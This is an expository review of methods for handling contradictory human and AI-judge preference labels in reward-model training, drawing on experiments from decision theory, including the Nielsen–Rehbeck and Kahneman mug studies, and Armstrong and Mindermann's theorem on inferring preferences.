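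The biggest gap in this experiment is that nobody trained a model on the original, undamaged labels. Without that result, we can't tell how much harm the reversed labels did or how much of it the repair undid. The added errors were also random, and random errors tend to average out in an ordinary fit even without repair.

Another experiment, on ranking documents by relevance to a search query, shows a possible benefit of consistency. Llama-3-8B agreed with the test labels on 75.0% of pairs after training on repaired labels, compared with 74.7% after training on damaged ones. But when a sorting algorithm used the model's pairwise choices to rank whole lists, repairing the labels raised the correlation with the reference ranking from 0.58 to 0.61. Sorting algorithms skip many comparisons by assuming that the choices are transitive, so a more consistent model could plausibly produce better lists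 with the same accuracy on pairs. However, the reference rankings came from GPT-3.5, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the results.

### Treating contradictions as random noise

Developers can also leave the comparisons alone and change how training treats them. The simplest method is label smoothing. If developers expect 10% of labels to be wrong, they count each label as nine-tenths of a vote for the recorded winner and one-tenth for the loser. If 70 of 100 labels favour A over B, the reward model then learns a preference of

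0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66, or 66%.

Applied to DPO, this is known as conservative DPO. Robust DPO moves the estimate the other way. It works out which true share would appear as 70% after 10% of the labels had flipped:

(0.70 − 0.10) / (1 − 2 × 0.10) = 0.75, or 75%.

Each method adjusts every pair by the same rule, so neither turns a cycle into a ranking. In the earlier cycle, label smoothing changes the 70% majorities to 66% and the robust correction changes them to 75%, but the cycle remains. Uneven data collection can also still determine which option ranks first. When labellers compared C with A only 10 times, an ordinary fit put A ahead of B by 0.63. Label smoothing reduces that gap to 0.49 and the robust correction increases it to 0.81, but A still comes first.

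Label smoothing can still be useful after a repair if every comparison agrees with one ranking, because an ordinary fit then has no best set of rewards. With 10% smoothing, the best reward gap for a pair on which everyone agrees is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The robust correction would make this problem worse, because it turns a unanimous result into an estimated true share above 100%.

Hu and colleagues discuss conservative and robust DPO but leave them out of their main comparisons. Their experiments and those on DGR include simpler methods that average over contradictions, such as win rates, Elo and Bradley-Terry. Removing cycles usually beat these by about a point. ContraSolver's results against a confidence filter varied more, from no real difference to a 12-point advantage. Since each study used its own models and tests, these figures don't show which approach is better in general.

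The choice should depend on where the contradictions come from. If a labeller presses the wrong key one time in ten, the robust correction suits the problem and doesn't need to find any cycles. If a judge applies different standards to different pairs, its errors aren't random, and no single error rate describes them. However, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that when judges disagree, their method of removing cycles promotes the majority view and may discard genuine disagreement as noise.

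### Coherent examples with the same accuracy

To find out whether coherence itself matters, researchers need to vary it while keeping the number of errors the same. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) did this with examples of a group's opinions. They wanted a language model to predict how people in a particular country, or supporters of a particular American party, would answer survey questions. They put example questions and answers in the prompt and didn't change the model's parameters.

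In this study, labels are coherent when each one can be predicted from the others. The researchers start with random labels for a country's answers. A language model calculates how likely each label is given all the others, and the researchers repeatedly change labels to raise the total. For example, if most labels describe a religious country, the search tends to label it as disapproving of gambling. This process uses no survey results, so the labels can be coherent but still wrong.

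For the comparison, the researchers changed some of the finished labels at random until the set was less coherent but had the same accuracy, to within half a percentage point. For example, both sets might have 16 of 20 labels correct, but the four errors in the coherent set might all make the country look slightly more religious than it is, while the four in the other set point in unrelated directions. The researchers made five of these less coherent sets and averaged the results.

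The coherent examples led to better predictions on all four benchmarks, with a gain of about eight points on the two survey sets. On the survey of 13 countries, they gave 71.7% accuracy, about the same as the 71.2% from examples with the true survey answers. The less coherent examples did no better on that survey than no examples.

This is good evidence that the number of wrong labels doesn't determine how much harm they do, but weaker evidence that coherence causes the improvement. The search tends to make errors that are plausible according to the language model, whereas random changes can produce glaring errors, such as a devout country that considers religion unimportant. A few absurd examples might lead the model to ignore the rest. To tell whether coherence or plausibility explains the improvement, researchers would need incoherent labels whose errors are individually just as plausible.

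The result is also weak evidence about cycles. The survey labels concern different questions, so they can't form a cycle such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A transitive ranking could have low coherence in this sense if the model detected no pattern in it.

### Judges that are consistent but wrong

Mahbub and colleagues found direct evidence that a more coherent set of labels can be less accurate. For the three countries with the worst results, Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, they replaced the four labels per country with the lowest model confidence with the true survey answers, then repeated the search for the remaining labels. Predictions improved for all three countries, and accuracy for Nigeria reached 70%, even though the labels became less coherent.

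*Taming the Judge* also found that more consistent judges weren't always more accurate. DeepSeek-V3.1 produced the fewest cycles but had poor accuracy. Across four versions of the instructions for Qwen3-32B, the more accurate versions produced more cycles, with a correlation of 0.98. The least accurate version gave 76.8% correct verdicts and cycles in 2.3% of sets, while the most accurate gave 85.7% and 6.7%. Four versions are too few to establish a general rule, and ties may explain part of the pattern. A tie counts as a wrong verdict but can't contribute to a cycle, so instructions that produce more ties lower both accuracy and the cycle rate.

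An AI judge that always preferred the longer answer would pass all three consistency tests. No repair based on cycles would change any of its verdicts, and a model trained on them would learn to write long answers. If the judge in the final evaluation also preferred long answers, the trained model would appear to have improved.

### The missing test on human labels

None of these studies repaired contradictions that arose when the same people judged the same pairs more than once. Without repeats, researchers can't tell whether a deleted comparison was a slip, a guess or a firm preference. A developer with repeated human labels could train one reward model on the original comparisons, one on repaired comparisons and one with label smoothing. A fourth should be trained after randomly deleting as many comparisons as the repair changed, to show whether it matters which ones the repair picks.

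The test should use new pairs that people judged the same way twice, and questions with a known correct answer. The pairs would show whether the repair preserves people's stable preferences, and the questions would show whether it improves correctness. Each version would need several training runs, because the differences in the existing experiments are often only a point or two.

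## Repair by asking people again, or asking differently

Developers who use an algorithm to repair someone's contradictory answers have to guess which ones she would take back. They could instead show her the contradiction and let her resolve it, or change the question so that fewer contradictions arise. Economists have tested the first approach on choices between gambles.

### Showing people the rules they broke

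In Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University students, were first shown rules for choosing between gambles. The rules were drawn as patterns of coloured circles. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a computer apply it for them or to make the choice themselves. If someone accepted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the computer would choose A over C for her. Any decision, including whether to accept a rule, could determine a participant's pay.

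Two of the six rules were transitivity and independence. The others were:

- Menu rule: someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A when only A and B are on offer. (Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.)
- Dominance: if one gamble has a better chance than another of paying more than any given amount, choose it.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part with something else in both leaves the choice unchanged.
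- Consistency: give the same answer whenever the same question comes up.

Participants accepted these rules about 85% of the time. They also saw the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A", and accepted only about 10% of those, so they weren't agreeing with everything.

They then made 33 choices that the researchers had selected to provoke violations. Accepting a rule didn't make people any better at following it, and 43% of those who accepted transitivity broke it at least once. In the last stage, participants saw each violation next to the rule they had accepted. They could change their choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

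| Rule | Violations | Left as they were | Gave up the rule | Changed choices to fit | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menu rule | 63 | 19% | 2% | 78% | 2% |
| Dominance | 194 | 49% | 21% | 29% | 1% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 17% | 5% | 66% | 12% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% | 5% |
| Consistency | 52 | 13% | 0% | 79% | 8% |
| All six | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% | 3% |
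| The six opposites | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% | 11% |

Participants were more than three times as likely to change their choices as to give up the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. The overall figure of 47% depends heavily on dominance, which accounts for 194 of the 468 violations. Weighting the six rules equally raises the figure to 57%.

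Part of the difference between the figures for transitivity and its opposite may arise because a random change is more likely to satisfy transitivity. When three choices between pairs form a circle, reversing any one of them produces a consistent ranking. Someone who accepted the opposite rule could satisfy it only by creating a circle, and just one of the three possible reversals does that. The researchers also didn't invite anyone to revise choices that already followed an accepted rule, which would have shown how often people change an answer merely because someone asks again.

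### Which revisions hold up

*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the same data, testing each rule separately and allowing for multiple violations by the same person. People revised their choices to fit the standard rule reliably more often than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and the menu rule. The test for consistency had little power because only 5% of participants had accepted the opposite rule.

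They then repeated the menu-rule part online with 451 Americans. On average, people corrected 21% of their violations of the menu rule and 7% of their violations of its opposite. The gap was much larger in the original laboratory data, where the rates were 71% and 17%, but those rates came from only 35 and 13 people. Some online participants may not have paid attention or understood the rules, since 51% of them accepted the opposite of the menu rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory.

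Independence did worse in Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and changed them to fit its opposite in 31% too. People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to give up independence, while those who scored above average did each about equally often. Less reflective people may defer to whatever rule they are shown, or they may find choices between gambles hard and welcome a rule. One participant, who switched every choice that broke the rule, wrote that those choices had been the most troubling to make.

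An older experiment had already cast doubt on independence. Leonard Savage, a statistician who defended the axiom, had made the Allais choices himself and then decided they were an error. *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (Slovic and Tversky, 1974) asked 29 people to make hypothetical choices of this kind. Each person then read an argument for the opposing position and chose again. Few of those who had violated independence changed their minds. Bayle and colleagues cite two larger recent experiments with similar results. The laboratory figures in the table are closer to these results than they seem, since participants kept their original choices in 63% of the violations of independence.

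Bayle and colleagues consider two explanations. People may reject independence, or they may fail to see how it applies to gambles made up of other gambles. The results for dominance support the second explanation. Few people probably reject dominance on principle, and 90% of participants accepted it, yet they left almost half of their violations unchanged. So a person who keeps a contradiction after seeing it may stand by both answers, or may not have understood what was wrong.

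The designs also put different kinds of pressure on people. Slovic and Tversky gave them an argument about a particular choice, while Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them a general rule they had already accepted. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both as forms of "education" or "preaching". In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball showed people their conflicting choices about retirement investments and let them reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that this procedure explains the conflict without stating the axiom. Among 596 Cornell students, reconsidered choices were on average more consistent with almost all the axioms tested, though the investments were hypothetical.

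This third design suits labelling best. A developer could show a labeller that she preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and ask whether she wants to change anything, with "leave as it is" as prominent as the other options. It would be sensible to ask sparingly. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, people left 31% of violations unchanged at the first opportunity to revise and 40% at the last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version with more opportunities, the share left unchanged rose from 33% to 65%.

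### Filling in the answers a ranking implies

Another approach prevents contradictions. After each answer, a program works out which other comparisons follow by transitivity, records them and never asks the labeller about them. In effect, this imposes the transitivity rule from Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment without asking her whether she wants it.

Four options form six pairs. Suppose that a labeller ranks them A, B, C, D, and the program asks about neighbours:

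| Question | Answer | Comparisons filled in |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | A | None |
| B or C? | B | A over C |
| C or D? | C | A over D, B over D |

With four options, three questions can settle all six pairs. The order isn't known in advance, so it will usually take more, but a good sorting method never needs more than five. For nine answers to a prompt, it needs at most 19 questions instead of 36.

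The saving has a price. Suppose the program begins with A and D, and the labeller presses the wrong key:

| Question | Answer | Comparisons filled in |
|---|---|---|
| A or D? | D, by mistake | None |
| A or B? | A | D over B |
| B or C? | B | A over C, D over C |

The program again stops after three questions. It has ranked her least favourite option first, so one slip has made three of the six comparisons wrong. If it had asked about all six pairs, her other five answers would have contradicted the mistaken one, and the repair that changes the fewest comparisons would have restored her ranking.

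Slips are common enough for this to matter. A labeller who gives her usual answer 80% of the time, roughly the rate implied by the three-day retest described earlier, will give three usual answers in a row only about half the time.

Filling in can also hide a real circular preference. In the earlier example with four of Tversky's gambles, the person prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, but also D to A. If the program begins with A and B, it records the ranking A, B, C, D. If it begins with A and D, it records D, A, B, C. Both rankings are free of contradictions, but whether D comes first or last depends on the order of the questions.

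Developers can ask about one or two of the pairs the program has already filled in and still avoid much of the work of asking about every pair. The most useful pair to ask about is the top and bottom of the ranking, because its implied answer depends on the longest chain of other answers. In the example with the slip, the program would ask about C and D, and her choice of C would reveal the contradiction. The program should also label implied comparisons, because otherwise a reward model will treat three answers as six independent pieces of evidence.

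Inferring missing answers by transitivity needs more care with ties than with preferences. Suppose the coffee drinker from the earlier example marks one lump of sugar as equal to two, and two as equal to three. A program that applies transitivity to ties will record one and three as equal too, although she can tell them apart. An answer of "cannot say" gives even less reason to infer other answers.

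### What the answer form allows

If a form has a "cannot say" button, the developers must decide what an undecided answer means for training. Suppose that, of 20 labellers, six prefer answer A, two prefer answer B and 12 have no preference:

| Treatment of the 12 undecided labellers | Share for A | Fitted reward gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 75% | 1.10 |
| Count each as half a vote for A and half for B | 60% | 0.41 |
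| Force a choice, A shown first, all pick the first answer | 90% | 2.20 |
| Force a choice, B shown first, all pick the first answer | 30% | −0.85 |

The last two rows assume an extreme position bias, but they show how a forced choice can turn indecision into a strong preference in either direction. Leaving out the undecided labellers avoids this, but the reward then depends on the eight people who had an opinion, so the model learns a fairly strong preference that most labellers don't share. Half-votes pull the reward gap towards zero, which suits people who judge the answers equally good. They are less appropriate for people who couldn't judge, because those people have given no evidence that the gap is small. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't judge" would let developers treat the two groups differently.

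Raters can overuse a "cannot say" button, since pressing it takes less effort than reading two long answers. Developers can check for this by including some pairs in which one answer is plainly better.

Recording how strongly labellers prefer one answer to another helps identify which contradictions to ask about again, although it can't show which judgement is right. If a labeller rates A slightly better than B, B slightly better than C, and C slightly better than A, the three answers may just be about equally good. Three "much better" judgements in the same circle suggest that the labeller switched standards between pairs.

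Repeating a question is the most direct check on carelessness, and people seem to want their repeated answers to match. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 85% accepted the rule that they should match, and those who broke it usually changed a choice to make them agree. A labeller who gives conflicting answers could therefore be shown both and asked to choose. She might pick one just to finish, so giving the same answer later, without the reminder, would be better evidence that she has made up her mind.

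Asking labellers for their reasons can explain circular preferences that no further ranking would resolve. If a labeller writes "more accurate" for two of her choices and "easier to read" for the third, she has used two criteria, and the developer can ask her how much each should count. But having to give reasons may also lead labellers to choose answers they would not otherwise prefer, because accuracy is easier to defend in writing than charm. Developers could measure this effect by asking a random half of the labellers for reasons and comparing the two halves' choices.

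### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Some contradictions arise because a question has two meanings. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a video game in which a vehicle delivers packages on a grid. In the basic scoring, each move subtracts a point, each coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. People saw two short stretches of driving and chose between them.

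Suppose the vehicle starts six moves from the goal. On path 1, it makes three moves, collects two coins and ends up seven moves from the goal. On path 2, it drives three moves straight towards the goal. Path 1 earns −1 point and path 2 earns −3, so path 1 is ahead so far. But if the vehicle plays as well as possible from there, it will finish with 42 points after path 1 and 44 after path 2, so path 2 reflects better decisions. If the Bradley-Terry formula uses the points earned on each path, it predicts that 88% of people will choose path 1. If it uses the points lost through poor decisions, called regret, it predicts 12%. Both predictions assume the same values for moves, coins and the goal.

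Most reward-learning methods use points on the path. People's untrained answers were closer to regret. A developer could change the formula to match them, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people answered instead. They tested four methods:

- They displayed each path's points or regret while people chose. This was a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the true reward.
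- They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and practise using it.
- They taught people in the delivery game and then tested them in a game with a spaceship and different scoring.
- They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

For each method, they compared the results with those of a control group. They first checked whether the answers fitted the intended formula better. They then fitted a reward to the answers and checked whether a vehicle trained on it played nearly perfectly more often:

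| Method | People per group | Points: better fit | Points: better reward | Regret: better fit | Regret: better reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 39–43 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it | 10 | Yes | No, worse | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in another game | 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | 9 | Slightly | Yes | No clear change | Yes |

Displaying the quantity and teaching it had the clearest effects on people's answers. Rewording the question takes almost no effort but did much less. People taught about regret may have failed to apply it to a new game because they were tired, since they reported more trouble concentrating. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already answered roughly in line with regret.

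These results need some caution. Most groups had only nine or ten people, and the statistical tests counted 50 answers from one person as 50 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers judged the learned rewards by looking at performance curves, without a formal test. They also excluded every "can't tell" answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether training made people more decisive.

Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw people's attention to where each path led. The new wording had no significant effect on that measure, but it moved people's answers significantly closer to those based on regret.

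The distinction between points and regret matters little for ordinary chatbot training, because people usually judge a single complete answer. It could matter more for long conversations or for software agents that carry out many steps. One labeller might prefer a reply that solves the immediate problem, while another might prefer one that asks a question and leads to a better result later. Unless the form specifies whether to judge immediate or later results, two careful labellers can contradict each other even when they want the same outcome.

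Labellers may also answer a different question from the one they were asked. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people answered differently when they believed their answers would train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. Designing the question therefore includes deciding what to tell labellers about how their answers will be used.

### Revealed or manufactured agreement

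All these methods can make answers look more coherent without bringing them closer to what people want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences, not the underlying values. A better fit is not enough to establish that they succeeded, because in their experiments people moved towards whichever quantity the researchers chose to display or teach. Someone who saw only the group trained on points might conclude that people naturally judge paths by points, but the control group shows that they don't.

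A better fit didn't guarantee a better reward either. Teaching people to use points made their answers fit the points formula better, but the vehicle trained on those answers performed worse. The researchers attribute this to a weakness in the formula, which can fail to identify the reward. In another game, teaching people to use regret produced a better reward without a better fit. The researchers could detect these discrepancies only because they had set the scoring themselves and taught it to everyone. Labellers judging chatbots use their own values, so there is no known scoring to check the learned reward against.

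A developer could still test for manufactured agreement by training two groups of labellers to use different formulas and fitting each group's answers with the formula it was taught. In the vehicle game, the two groups should give opposite answers about the two paths, but both fits should recover the same values for moves, coins and the goal. If the same finished results score best under both fitted rewards, the training has probably changed only how people express their preferences. Systematic differences would mean that at least one group's reward reflects its training. But agreement could also come from a bias in both sets of training materials, such as examples in which the longer answer always wins. So the developer should also let people, including some untrained ones, use the resulting systems without knowing which is which, and ask them a few weeks later which they would keep.

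Asking people to revise their answers requires a different control, because they may change them to please whoever is asking. The opposite rules in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment provide one. In the online experiments, the menu rule passes this test but independence does not. A developer who plans to show labellers an argument for consistency should show some of them an equally polished argument for keeping both answers. If the two arguments change people's minds equally often, the revisions show little more than that people can be persuaded.

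With transitive filling-in, consistent answers are no evidence that the labeller's preferences are consistent, because the program would produce them even if she chose by tossing a coin. Developers can test the filled-in answers by secretly asking her about some of those pairs and repeating some of the questions she answered directly. If she confirms the implied answers as often as she repeats her own, filling in has done little harm. Implied answers should pass this test easily for options far apart in the ranking, since those are usually the easiest to compare. If she repeats her own answers 80% of the time but confirms only 55% of the implied ones, the program has been recording preferences she doesn't have.

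## Deciding which of two conflicting answers to keep

A developer can't always resolve a conflict by asking the person who gave the answers. The labeller may no longer be available, and people who see their own contradictions often leave them as they are. The developer must then decide which answer was the mistake.

In 1990, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. The median student valued the mug at $3.12. Other students received the mug first and said what prices they would sell it for, and their median value was $7.12. Students in both groups went home with either a mug or some money, so the options were the same. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out that owning a mug for a few minutes seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But that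 doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

### Correcting for a known bias

If psychologists have measured a bias, a developer can try to subtract it. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) does this for utilities measured with the standard gamble. Infante and colleagues illustrate the method with a physician who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's earlier survey answers.

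Suppose the patient's point of indifference was a 0.9 chance of full health, which at face value gives her illness a utility of 0.90. But according to prospect theory, a theory of how people actually choose, they treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman described this distortion with the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and put γ at 0.61 for gains. When p is 0.9, the top of the fraction is 0.938 and the bottom is 1.318, so w is 0.71. If the patient weighed the gamble as though full health had a weight of 0.71, her indifference means that the illness has a utility of 0.71.

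| Probability at which the person is indifferent | Corrected utility |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 |

The correction can change the treatment. Suppose an operation restores full health 80% of the time and otherwise kills the patient. The physician should not operate if the illness has a utility of 0.90, but should if the utility is corrected to 0.71. Yet the patient said she needed a 90% chance of success, so she would have refused this operation if offered it. Using the corrected value overrules her on almost exactly the question she answered. This is right if she misjudged what 90% means, but not if she understood it and dreads an early death.

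The result also depends on which biases the physician includes. A patient may treat the illness as her starting point and weigh losses from it more heavily than gains. If losses count double and the same weighting formula applies to them, the corrected utility falls to 0.66.

Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend the corrected figures only when nobody can resolve the inconsistencies with the person directly. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the standard gamble and a second method, in which the researcher fixes the gamble and asks which guaranteed outcome is equally good. This is useful evidence for the correction, but the two methods could still agree on a wrong value, because both corrections assume that departures from expected utility are errors. The γ of 0.61 also comes from other people's choices, so it would distort the answers of someone who weighs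 probabilities correctly.

Because w rises with p, the correction never changes which of two illnesses ranks as worse, so it can't break a cycle such as the academic's preferences among her three contracts. A developer would need a theory of bias that picks out one of the three choices to break such a cycle.

### Inferring preferences from inconsistent behaviour

Some theories of bias can identify particular choices as biased. A program that assumes people mostly choose what they prefer will infer that a daily smoker prefers smoking, even if she wishes she could quit. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that also accounts for false beliefs and temptation. It can model people who divide the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures their impatience. Such a person may take $100 today over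 $110 tomorrow, but choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30.

Suppose the discount rate k is 1, so that Alice divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of steps to it. She values a donut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10. The café is seven steps away, and she passes a donut shop after five. At the start, the donut is worth 6/6 = 1 and the meal 10/8 = 1.25, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the donut is worth 6 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth only 10/3, or about 3.3, so she buys the donut. Beth has the same tastes but foresees that she would buy the donut, so she takes an eight-step route that avoids the shop.

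Evans and colleagues showed their program three walks by one person, who ate at the donut shop twice and took a roundabout route to the café once. The program estimated a 59% probability that the person preferred the café. A version that did not account for temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as random.

In a check of the program against human intuition, 54% of the 50 people who saw the three walks inferred a preference for the café, which is too close to an even split to support much. In a separate test with 120 people, explanations involving temptation got the highest ratings, but the participants had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café.

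The program could find a preference for the café because Evans and colleagues had defined the real preference as the one without the discount for delay. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, note that people disagree about which choice to trust. Some trust the one made in advance, because temptation influenced it less, while others trust the one made on the spot, because only then does the person fully appreciate the pleasure.

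A person may also act inconsistently because she is still learning what works. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer someone's goal by watching her improve at a task. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

### Misreading the question

Sometimes neither answer is a mistake, and the developer is wrong about what the labeller was judging. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two short clips of a fast car near a brick wall. The first ends when the car is about to crash, while the second shows it escaping a crash with a scrape. The usual formula adds up only what happens within each clip, so the scrape makes the second clip worse. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people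 would prefer the second clip, and a developer who used the formula to screen labels would throw out their sensible answers.

Two careful labellers can also contradict each other in this way. Suppose a safe option scores 0, while a risky one is equally likely to gain 11 or lose 10. The risky option gains 0.5 on average, so taking it is a slightly better decision. The labellers compare a clip of a player choosing the safe option with a clip of a player taking the risk and losing. A labeller who judges results prefers the safe clip, and one who judges decisions prefers the risky one. The developer shouldn't discard either answer, but needs to know which question each labeller was answering.

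If the prize were 9, the risk would no longer be worth taking, but a labeller who judges results would still rank winning first, getting nothing second and losing last. If her answers contain no errors, the reward model therefore can't learn from them whether to take the risk. It can learn this from answers based on the quality of the decision.

Knox and colleagues collected judgements from online workers in a version of the delivery game described earlier, and regret predicted those judgements better than points did. The regret formula assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when labellers know little about the task.

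### Why behaviour alone cannot identify the mistake

All these methods require someone to assume what the error looks like. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from her biases, so a more ambitious program couldn't learn both just by watching her.

They divide a person into a reward, which is what she wants, and a planner, which is the process that turns her wants into actions, biases included. An observer sees only the actions. For any reward at all, some planner would produce exactly those actions. Suppose one student would pay up to $3.12 for a mug and would sell it for no less than $7.12:

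| What she wants | How she acts on it |
|---|---|
| A mug, which is worth $3.12 to her | Overrates what she owns |
| A mug, which is worth $7.12 to her | Underrates what she doesn't own |
| A mug, which is worth more to her once she owns it | Makes no mistakes |
| Nothing | Follows habits that serve no purpose |
| To come out of every trade as badly as possible | Always does the opposite of what would achieve this |

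Watching her for longer doesn't help, because all five explanations fit even when the observer knows what she would do in every situation, as the proof assumes.

Choosing the simplest explanation of the student's behaviour doesn't rule out empty ones, such as "she wants to do whatever she does" or "she wants nothing and just acts this way". Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation must reproduce the student's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The programs for the empty explanations need only that description and a few extra lines, so these explanations are among the simplest available.

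Simplicity can't even separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. Suppose a program describes someone who wants money and is fairly good at getting it. Adding a minus sign to the reward, and another to the planner so that it pursues the opposite of what it is given, produces a program that describes someone who hates money and fails at nearly every attempt to lose it. Both programs predict the same behaviour, and the second is only slightly longer.

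These results hold for programming languages in which such operations are short, including the usual ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the empty ones. For example, they argue that a full account of a person's biases would have to specify why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. They haven't proved the conjecture, but the result about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

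A wrong guess about what a person wants could serve her badly. Whatever a machine does for her, some reward that fits her behaviour would make its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose using what they call normative assumptions, which specify what counts as a mistake and can't be learned from observation. Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that distorting probabilities is a mistake, and Evans and colleagues assume the same about giving in to temptation. An ordinary reward model also relies on such an assumption. Using the Bradley-Terry formula means assuming that people choose the better option more often than the worse one. If a labeller reliably chose what she didn't want, the reward learned from her choices would have every sign reversed.

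Knowing how a person reached her decision can also help. In one example, Alice holds strong cards at poker, but her opponent Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. Seeing how she reasoned would show which explanation is correct, but the observer would first have to know which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

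Despite the theorem, developers can make practical progress with modest assumptions. If a developer assumes that an answer's position on the screen is no reason to prefer it, they can use the data to estimate how much position affected each labeller. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. But the developer still has to supply them, and can't claim to have inferred them from the labels.

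### The dispute over true preferences

Correcting a bias makes sense only if the person has an underlying preference that the bias distorts. Many economists assume that people have consistent preferences, which they would act on if they had full information, complete attention, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Reconstructing these preferences is called preference purification. Infante and colleagues object that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that nobody has given a psychological account of this inner agent.

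"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" describes an ordinary man called Joe who visits a cafeteria and takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and every relevant fact. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but these facts may not determine which is better overall. If they don't, he can still feel drawn to whichever is at the front and take it without making an error of reasoning. Removing all of Joe's mistakes might therefore leave his choices as inconsistent as before.

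A defender of purification could say that a truly rational person must rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to settle on cake or fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. But a preference he made up to meet this requirement is not one Joe had all along.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman had defended purification as a way to measure people's welfare. In *On the Econ within* (2016), he questions the claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. He also questions the view that policy should make choosing easier for people instead of satisfying their purified preferences. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attacked.

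The cafeteria argument is convincing against the assumption that a true preference always exists, but it doesn't rule out correcting mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that a customer who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has probably made a mistake, because prices provide a standard that doesn't depend on how she sees the options. Similarly, a developer can reasonably correct a labeller who preferred an answer because she missed a false date in it. But if she prefers a formal tone when the formal answer comes first and a casual tone when the casual one does, she may have no preference about tone to recover.

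### Keeping only the comparisons that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel had already developed an approach that doesn't need an inner agent. In their approach, x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the setting. A setting includes anything about the situation that may affect her choice but shouldn't affect what is good for her, such as which option comes first. Where her choices conflict, their advice is "to live with whatever ambiguity remains".

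The student prefers the mug to $3 and $8 to the mug, whether or not she owns it, so the method keeps both comparisons. For sums between $3.12 and $7.12, her answer depends on whether she owns the mug, so the method gives no ranking.

To see how much of a labeller's ranking can be kept in a larger case, suppose she ranks four answers in four sessions. Her order is A, B, C, D in the morning; B, A, D, C in the afternoon; and A, D, B, C in the evening. In the fourth session, she is careless and gives D, C, B, A.

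| Sessions included | Comparisons that never reverse | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | All | 6 of 6 |
| Morning and afternoon | A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D | 4 of 6 |
| Morning, afternoon and evening | A over C, A over D, B over C | 3 of 6 |
| All four | None | 0 of 6 |

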